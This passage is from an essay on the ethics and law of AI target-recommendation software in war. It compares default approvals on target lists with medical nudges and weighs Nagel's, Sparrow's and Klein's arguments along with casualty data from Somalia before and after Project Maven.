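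*Cluster Randomized Pragmatic Clinical Trial Testing Behavioral Economic Implementation Strategies*, which reports a trial in cancer clinics, sets out the usual ethical test for such changes. Opting out must remain easy, and the doctor must keep the full range of clinical choices. Both requirements protect the doctor's freedom to choose, though the patient takes the drugs. This test can be enough in medicine because other things protect the patient. The hospital has evidence that the default suits nearly everyone, the doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest, and the patient can usually ask questions and refuse. An officer owes the people on a target list a check that they are lawful targets, and owes civilians care to limit the harm, but does not have to act for the benefit of either group, and neither can refuse. Passing the hospital test would therefore show only that a target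 list protects the officer's freedom to choose.

Richardson (2020), in *How Should Clinicians' Performance Be Assessed*, discusses a fictional case in which a default contributes to a death. Dr R, a trainee in intensive care, puts a 60-year-old woman with lung disease on a ventilator and accepts the hospital ordering system's default pressure settings, as colleagues and supervisors have done before. The settings are probably too high for her, and she dies eight hours after admission.

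Richardson thinks Thaler and Sunstein might reply that Dr R could have changed the settings and should take complete responsibility. She rejects this because defaults strongly affect behaviour, often without people's awareness, and affect trainees most. She would judge Dr R against doctors with the same training who faced the same defaults. If any of them might have made the same mistake, the hospital should not discipline him. She would also assign some responsibility to the senior doctor who should have checked the settings and to the hospital, which probably gave no clear instructions.

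Her standard would help after a mistaken strike. Suppose an officer approves a school bus that arrived pre-selected as a target. Investigators could show the same screen to 100 officers with similar training. If 80 approved the bus, it would be unfair to punish the officer who did so in the war, and the army would need to change the screen. But the comparison would only help decide whom to blame. The duty to verify targets would still apply, since the failure of 80 officers to look at the picture would not make looking at it any less feasible.

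Richardson doesn't conclude that hospitals should abandon defaults. Without a default, Dr R would have had to think, but the same settings may have saved other doctors from simple slips, and the net effect could still have been good for patients. She recommends testing a similar tool where little is at stake, then introducing it on a small scale and monitoring the results. She also wants clinicians to be able to see the basis of a recommendation. An army could follow most of this advice. It could run the first test in exercises, where organizers know which lorries are military, but monitoring would be harder than in a hospital, which knows which of its patients died.

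Little of the research on hospital nudges looks at doctors as the people being nudged. Sant’Anna, Vilhelmsson and Wolf (2021) began their review, *Nudging healthcare professionals in clinical settings*, because little was known about how nudging is used on health professionals. *Critical Care Physicians’ Perspectives on Nudging in Communication*, a study of 54 critical care physicians in Boston, looks instead at doctors who nudge patients. It reports that they saw nudging as a natural part of talking to patients, but most had ethical concerns about it, even though they were trying to help the people they were nudging.

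Parents who decide for a newborn are more like the officer, since someone else lives with the result. *Neonatology in Austria* argues that medical staff sometimes can't avoid nudging such parents and should therefore be open with them about influences such as framing. It also argues that staff are responsible for these influences because they can reasonably be expected to know about them. By that reasoning, a software designer who pre-selects approvals can't claim ignorance of the effect, since psychologists have published so much about defaults.

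### Orders and nudges

A soldier might think this concern about influence is misplaced. Armies tell officers where to go, whom to fight and when to stop, and officers who accept that can hardly object to the order of a target list. This is a good reply to anyone who complains on the officer's behalf. Officers have agreed to let others make many of their decisions, and they may also have agreed, in Schubert's sense, to let software do some of their deliberating.

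Responsibility is clearer when an officer receives an order than when software pre-selects a target. An officer ordered to strike a lorry knows that a commander has chosen it. The officer can ask why and record an objection, and must refuse if the order is plainly criminal. The commander answers for the order. When the lorry is pre-selected, nobody has ordered a strike. The record shows that the officer approved the strike, but may not mention the programmer who wrote the default or the commander who picked the threshold.

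The officer may not protest about this either. Gingerich describes an employee who prefers a different health plan but never fills in the simple form, and ends up with large medical bills. She might blame her employer, but she might also blame herself, because blaming the default means admitting that she was careless. An officer who has approved a mistaken strike has the same reason not to blame the screen, and also has a professional reputation to protect. Hansen and Jespersen argue that people who deliberately shape a choice are responsible for doing so. That seems right, but it has little practical effect unless an investigator can find out who they were.

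The contrast with orders has exceptions. A commander can let it be known that a unit ought to approve more targets without ordering it to. A nudge can also be as open as an order. An army could print on each list the name of the person who chose the sorting rule and the threshold, and require that person to sign for them. The nudge might work just as well, since de Ridder and colleagues found that disclosing a nudge usually makes little difference to its effect, but someone other than the officer would have to answer for it.

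The officer and the people at risk can be wronged in different ways. Dr R would have a fair grievance if the hospital punished him alone for accepting its own default settings. An officer could have the same grievance, and might carry the guilt for years. But the farmer gains nothing from the officer's autonomy as such. He needs somebody with the power to stop the strike to check whether he is a lawful target. A commander who examines the evidence carefully and then orders the strike has made that check, even though the officer had almost no say. If a designer's default leads to an unexamined approval, the farmer goes unchecked, even though the officer was formally free to decide.

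A pension nudge may harm the same person whose reason it bypasses, so critics of nudging did not need to separate the two complaints. In targeting, the officer's reasoning matters mainly because it protects other people, and bypassing it mainly wrongs them. How badly it wrongs them depends on the earlier steps. If analysts had already examined the lorry properly, a default at the last step would have wronged the farmer much less.

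### Flags on schools and required reasons

Some nudges make it harder to do harm. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *No Pushing, no Shoving. Instead, Nudges in the Right Direction*, an informatics nurse describes one of the earliest in medicine. If a doctor orders a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, a message appears, and the doctor must change the order or give a valid reason for it. Targeting software could likewise flag any proposed target near a school and require the officer to give a written reason before approving it.

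There is some evidence that such requirements work. In the cancer-clinic trial, nudges that combined defaults with a duty to justify departing from them significantly raised the odds that patients received treatment for smoking. Because the trial tested the two together, we cannot tell how much the duty to justify contributed.

Welcoming a required reason for approvals may look inconsistent after objecting to one for rejections. The hypothetical officer who needed 2 seconds to approve a candidate and 40 to reject one had little time left for examination. Requiring a reason for approvals instead reverses those times. Suppose the officer has 10 minutes for 12 candidates and approves 3. If rejections are slow, the clicking and typing take 366 seconds and leave about 20 seconds to examine each candidate. If approvals are slow, the clicking and typing take 138 seconds and leave about 39. But if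 the officer approves 9 of the 12, the results are reversed, so a required reason for approvals gives officers more time to examine each candidate only where most candidates are unlawful.

A better defence of requiring a reason for approving a target is that it makes the officer think about the evidence. Someone who has to write down why a lorry is a military objective must do the kind of thinking that, according to the bypass objection, nudges prevent. An officer who has to justify a rejection must instead argue for leaving alone a person whom the law already presumes to be a civilian. A flag on a school can also prompt thought because it draws attention to a fact that matters, so it is more like a seat-belt alarm than an apple placed at eye level.

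These devices can fail in ordinary ways. Officers under pressure may type "checked" as their reason every time unless somebody reads a sample. In a crowded city, nearly every candidate is close to a school or clinic, so a flag would hardly distinguish one from another. An officer used to the flags may assume an unflagged entry is clear, which is dangerous if the map is out of date.

Other protective nudges, like a no-strike default, don't prompt thought. Software could dim the candidates near schools or move them to the bottom of the list, and a hurried officer would then attack fewer of them without deciding to. Someone who thinks bypassing reason is always wrong has to reject this along with the pre-selected approval, but someone who thinks it is wrong mainly because of what it does to the people at risk can accept it, since the families near the school would presumably be glad of it. This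 is the only case where the standard of "better off, as judged by themselves" fits people other than the officer.

But if one of those candidates is a launcher that is shelling a town, the people there might judge themselves worse off. The presumption of civilian status supports a nudge against striking while the evidence is doubtful. Once officers have verified a launcher in an empty field, a display that led them to overlook it would protect only its crew. Reminding them that they have not yet decided whether to strike it would nudge them towards striking, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with that. A consistent critic can therefore judge a nudge by whether it helps the officer's decisions better reflect the reasons for and against each attack, and by whose purposes it serves, as Parmer's grocer illustrates, rather than accept it merely because it discourages striking.

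People who live with a nudge can sometimes help design it. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership describes doctors who worked with software experts on a system that nudges clinicians to order scans only when needed, and argues that such cooperation helps avoid mistakes. Officers could help design their own screens in the same way. The farmer can't take part, but an army could ask military lawyers or a humanitarian organization to act for people like him. They could write mock entries for ambulances, school buses and farm lorries, and record which ones officers approve.

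## How much deliberation a decision to kill requires

An employee who joins a pension scheme without thinking about it has done nothing wrong, but few people would say the same of an officer who approves a strike that way. A nudge that is harmless in pension enrolment might therefore be wrong on a target list, because killing demands more reflection. How much more is hard to say. The law of war requires commanders to make a judgement but doesn't specify how long they should spend on it, and philosophers disagree about whether attackers owe careful thought to the people they attack or should think carefully only because it prevents mistakes.

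### What the law asks commanders to weigh

The proportionality rule sets no number for "excessive" civilian harm, so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available before the attack. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and calls for common sense and good faith. But sincerity is not enough. The lawyers Frits Kalshoven and Liesbeth Zegveld ask whether an alert, reasonably well-informed attacker who used the available information sensibly could have foreseen the excessive harm.

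A commander has to weigh military advantage against harm to civilians, and the two share no common unit. Some legal scholars therefore object to software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate. Such software would judge a strike by how closely it resembled the training examples, while the law requires a judgement about the particular strike. An officer who hears that 200 displaced people moved last night into the school across the road from a launcher knows at once that this matters, even though nobody listed it in advance as something to check.

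A defender can reply that people have no fixed standard for proportionality either, and that a model trained on the verdicts of experienced commanders might be more consistent than one tired officer. Even if that is true, it shows only that the model would often agree with a good commander, not that an officer who accepts its verdict has weighed anything. Software that estimates how many people live next door is less of a problem than software that calls a strike proportionate, because it leaves the officer to do the weighing rather than only to agree or disagree.

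Showing an officer a verdict on the screen also puts the questions in the wrong order. The law first requires attackers to take every feasible precaution, such as waiting for a quieter hour or using a smaller bomb. The proportionality test then applies to whatever harm they still expect. An officer who starts with a verdict of "proportionate" may never ask whether the harm could be avoided.

Armed forces put numbers on this judgement before they had such software. For some years the United States used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set how many civilian deaths a commander could accept in a strike without asking someone more senior. According to Geoffrey Corn, an American scholar of the law of war, their purpose was to send difficult decisions up the chain of command, not to define what was lawful. But a cut-off can also act as an anchor. A commander with a limit of 15 and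 an estimate of 14 has permission to decide, and may easily mistake that permission for a reason to strike. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

None of these rules sets a minimum time or requires the last person in the chain to do all the thinking. Analysts, planners and lawyers share the work, and an officer who approves a strike on a launcher in ten seconds may be properly relying on a colleague who spent the afternoon on it. The law does rule out an attack that nobody has verified or weighed. Human Rights Watch goes further and wants a moratorium until armed forces can ensure, among other things, "deliberative and informed decision-making" whenever they use force, at a speed and scale that the people using the systems can cope with.

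### What an attacker owes the person under attack

A diligent colleague may satisfy the law, but the moral argument for deliberation starts from the person under attack. In 1972, during the Vietnam War, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *War and Massacre* that hostile treatment of any person must be justified by something about that person. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you may argue about the fare, but you may not mock his accent or flatten his tyres, because neither has anything to do with the quarrel. Likewise, soldiers may fire a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades at them, but they may not shoot his wife and children to stop him, even if that would work.

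Nagel thinks that soldiers can kill an enemy and still treat him as a person, provided they aim the attack at what makes him dangerous. Otherwise, the killing becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation", in which the attacker takes the easiest path to some goal. He tentatively suggests asking whether the attacker could offer the justification to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could say "It's either you or me." Nobody could sensibly tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender.

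Applied to a target list, the test separates good reasons from bad ones quite clearly. An officer could justify an attack to a lorry driver by telling him that he was carrying missiles to a launcher. Telling him "You were at the top of the list" would fail the test, because that reason includes no facts about him. Even if the lorry did turn out to be carrying missiles, an officer who relied on the ranking would still have approved the attack for the wrong reason.

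Nagel's argument requires an attacker to have the right reason to kill, but it doesn't require a slow decision. A soldier under grenade attack has only a second or two to decide, and still meets the requirement. A hurried officer can fail to meet it without any ill will.

Someone who judges actions by their overall results can resist the argument. Nagel admits that a utilitarian would also offer victims a justification, that their deaths prevented more deaths elsewhere, and would expect a reasonable victim to accept it. He thinks this overlooks the special relation an attacker enters into with a victim, but says his idea of this relation needs much more development.

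### From autonomous weapons to a person with a list

Philosophers have mostly used arguments like Nagel's against weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, defends a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless humans have determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case." Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect* (2016), draws on Nagel's idea that war must remain a relation between persons and observes that when an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody seems to decide whether the target should live or die.

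On the face of it, neither argument applies to a reviewing officer, who is a human being making a determination. Sparrow also weakens his own case by allowing that the officer who launches an autonomous weapon might supply the missing relation, just as a missile officer can when firing at coordinates 1,000 km away without knowing who is there. If that is enough, an officer who looks at a picture of a particular lorry has a stronger claim to have supplied it. Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel, draws this conclusion about decision-support systems in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that people who decide whether to act on a system's output still show respect for those they affect, even though the machine comes between them.

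But the concession depends on the officer actually deciding. Under "strike unless vetoed", forces attack any candidate target the officer doesn't reach, which Asaro's duty plainly forbids. A pre-selected approval satisfies the duty in form, because someone clicked to confirm it. But an officer who would have confirmed any entry has made no determination about the lorry, and the programmer who set the threshold didn't consider it either.

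A badly arranged target list can lead to less deliberation than some autonomous weapons do. Sparrow accepts that such weapons might be reliable where there are few civilians, as in anti-submarine warfare. A commander who spends hours checking a stretch of sea before releasing one has thought about who might be there. An officer working through a list may no longer be thinking about that by the two-hundredth approval of a shift, even though a human has approved every strike.

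Treaty law is likely to treat the two cases the other way round. In November 2026 governments were considering whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the definition before them covers only systems that both select a target and strike it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) notes that this would leave out software such as Maven, which identifies targets for people to strike.

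Sparrow has another argument that does not depend on who decides. He argues that what counts as disrespect is partly a matter of convention, as with the treatment of corpses, and cites a survey in which the public was very hostile to robots that kill. He thinks that sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin". Perhaps the reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza shocked readers for a similar reason. This argument would weaken, however, if people got used to the practice. Sharkey (2018) lists several authors who doubt that arguments against autonomous weapons should rest on human dignity at all.

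### Commanders who recognize what to do

Even someone who accepts that a decision to kill needs real judgement can deny that judgement has to be slow. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that the commanders mostly hadn't compared options, as the researchers had expected them to. They recognized the situation as familiar, thought of a course of action that usually worked, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem, all of which could take seconds.

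In Klein's best-known example, a lieutenant took his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He ordered everyone out, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed because the fire was in the basement. He could not explain the decision at the time and put it down to a sixth sense. But the decision depended closely on the facts. If the fire had been smaller, louder and cooler, it would have matched his expectations and he would have stayed.

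Officers can presumably also learn to make sound judgements quickly. An artillery officer who has studied launchers for 15 years may see at a glance that a shape is not a launcher, and would gain nothing from a rule requiring everyone to think for five minutes. Klein's evidence is a stronger reply than Levy's defence of nudges to anyone who equates respect for the target with slowness, because Levy relies on fast processes in general, while Klein's evidence concerns professionals making life-and-death decisions in their own field.

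In a 2009 article, Klein himself agreed with Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, that people can trust expert intuition only when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence does not show that these conditions hold. Recognizing launchers could meet these conditions if officers train on images whose contents the trainers know. Recognizing a fighter from his phone calls and movements is much less likely to meet them, because the officer seldom finds out who he was. It is even harder to see how anyone could get feedback on whether expected civilian harm was "excessive".

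Deciding by recognition also leaves out the comparison of options that the law sometimes requires. Klein's commanders took the first course of action that seemed to work, but an attacker choosing among several similar objectives must attack the one that endangers civilians least.

An arranged list may also keep experts from noticing the cues they need. The lieutenant noticed the heat and silence without first seeing a label such as "kitchen fire, 0.92". An officer who sees the label before the footage may respond to the label instead of recognizing the lorry.

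Expert recognition and thoughtless agreement can look the same from the outside. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been skilled and confirming obvious cases, or may equally have stopped looking. We can't tell which from the speed, but we could find out by slipping in a few wrong entries and seeing whether the officer rejected them.

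Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* about how officers will acquire such skill. They start from Aristotle's view that people learn practical wisdom by practising it, as they learn courage by doing brave things. On that view, an officer who habitually defers to software is practising deference. They conclude that software that cuts deliberation short could weaken commanders' judgement even while it improved their decisions, though they also think that officers who ignore a useful tool lack prudence. They do not measure this loss of skill. But if they are right, today's fast experts learned on slower work that machine-arranged target lists may take away from their successors.

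### If the list saves lives

The other reply is that the officer may not have thought at all, but that this shouldn't matter to anyone on the ground. If an arranged list leads to fewer mistaken strikes than unaided human judgement, then relying on slower thought instead means more dead civilians. A family killed after an hour of reflection is no better off than one killed after a ten-second glance. On this view deliberation is valuable for the mistakes it prevents, and if something else prevents more of them, insisting on deliberation puts the officer's conscience ahead of other people's lives.

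Careful procedures haven't stopped people from killing civilians by mistake. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, recall the 2015 American strike on a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients, and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, including an aid worker. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on a review of thousands of incidents to identify what causes such harm and which causes AI might address. In one incident, a pilot mistakenly linked information about a threat to a place where there were civilians and friendly troops, and attacked it. Software that compared the threat's location with the target's might well have caught the error.

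Supporters of Maven make stronger claims. Kraus reports that one team member blamed Google's resistance to the project for the Kabul deaths, arguing that the ten people would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Nobody can check that, and Kraus thinks the overall effect of automation on civilian deaths is unclear.

Sparrow objects that killing fewer civilians than before is the wrong standard. Someone who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because others usually kill three. He thinks we can reasonably expect people never to kill civilians deliberately or negligently, even though they often fall short. This is a good answer to an officer who uses averages as an excuse, but it is less help to an army choosing between two screens that will both lead to some mistakes. In that case, fewer deaths is surely a reason to prefer one of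 them.

Another version of the reply is that if civilians near a launcher would rather face the more accurate weapon, we should respect that preference. Sparrow answers that their preference isn't real consent, because they choose under threat of a worse attack by the same army. He is right about consent, but the preference is still evidence about which option is less bad for them, and that is enough for the argument from outcomes.

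Pfaff tries to show that reducing deaths can be a form of respect. He borrows a principle from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, that people act for someone's sake if they follow a rule that is sometimes to that person's advantage and never to their disadvantage. On this principle, if precise targeting puts no one at greater risk, using it shows respect for everyone it might affect, whoever or whatever makes the decision.

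The condition is demanding, because software can reduce total civilian deaths while raising the risk to some civilians. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 civilians, 1,000 of whom drive lorries, unaided officers would kill 30 people, spread evenly, so everyone runs a risk of 0.3 per cent. With the software only 20 die, but 10 of them are lorry drivers, because the software tends to mistake their vehicles for military ones. The drivers' risk rises to 1 per cent, while everyone else's falls to about 0.1 per cent. An army might still be right to use the software, but it couldn't tell the drivers that it was doing so for their sake.

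Most of the benefits that the argument's defenders describe come from better information, such as knowing that a location holds friendly troops. An army can have that information without a pre-selected approval or a screen that rewards speed. To justify those features, a defender would have to compare the same software with and without them, and show that fewer civilians died with them even though officers deliberated less.

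### Somalia before and after Maven

An early test of whether such software saves civilians comes from Somalia, where Maven's first algorithms arrived in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an analysis published by The Intercept and the British monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and the analysis compares its records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

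| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the extra deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The remaining 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but chance alone would produce a gap as large about one time in four or five.

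The comparison can't show what caused any of this, because other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration relaxed the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the harm from each, or both.

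It is unclear how much the forces in Somalia used the software. Kraus reports that the special operators there found it useless at first and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles, though its detections were still wrong more than half the time. Which strikes drew on it remains classified, as *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports is also the case for the parallel campaigns in Iraq and Syria. So some of the 153 strikes "after Maven", possibly most of them, may have been carried out without it.

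The death counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, although its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. Airwars counted far more, and its figures are minimums. Part of the rise could come from better counting if local reporting improved after 2017.

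Given these weaknesses, a before-and-after comparison would look much the same whether Maven made things worse or prevented some deaths that looser rules would otherwise have caused. To tell which happened, researchers would need records of which strikes used the software, or a similar campaign under the same new rules without it. Shabibi's narrower claim, that nobody has shown a benefit, still holds. It matters because Palantir calls Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians", and the argument from outcomes depends on evidence that lives are saved.

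The Somalia case is also evidence about detection, not about a ranked list with a default approval. Shabibi describes another case in which the link between detection and harm is clearer. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who said he had been going home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

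If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and that detection led to the deaths of two civilians. Better detection does not by itself mean that fewer of the wrong people are killed. Somebody still had to work out who was inside, in the middle of a raid, and we don't know how the commander did so. Anyone who learned about the attack only from the official finding would have had no reason to decide differently the next time. Klein and Kahneman worried about this kind of missing feedback.

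### The bypass that matters most

"Bypassing reason" can mean four things. The one that matters most for a decision to kill is that the decision doesn't track reasons, meaning the officer would have approved the attack whatever the facts were. The duty to verify exists to make approval depend on what the target is. On Nagel's account, the justification for an attack must rest on something about the victim, which an approval that would have been given for anyone can't provide. Someone who cares only about outcomes should also be worried, because an officer whose approval doesn't depend on the facts will catch none of the software's mistakes.

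The other meanings matter less, or matter because of this one. Klein's lieutenant shows that an automatic process can follow the facts closely, so it is not a serious objection that an approval was automatic. The officer's ability to resist the software matters because an officer who spots a clinic must be able to reject the target, but that ability protects nobody if the officer never looks. The designer's intentions affect who deserves blame, but a well-meaning designer can still produce a screen that officers approve without reading.

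This does not settle whether a person has to do the tracking. If software told farm lorries from military ones better than any officer, someone who cared only about outcomes would let the officer confirm its choices on trust, while Nagel and Asaro would still want a human being to respond to the facts about the target. The need to judge proportionality gives their side some practical support too, because the possible reasons against an attack can't all be listed in advance. Families may have moved into a school the night before, for example, and software may miss any reason its builders did not foresee.

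A decision therefore needs as much deliberation as it takes to stay sensitive to those reasons. A trained officer may need only a glance at a verified launcher in an empty field. A lorry outside a clinic, or a man whom software has flagged because of his phone records, is hard to judge by trained recognition, so someone has to stop and think. The average of 50 seconds per candidate in the invented example is probably more than the officer needs for the launcher and far too little for the man.
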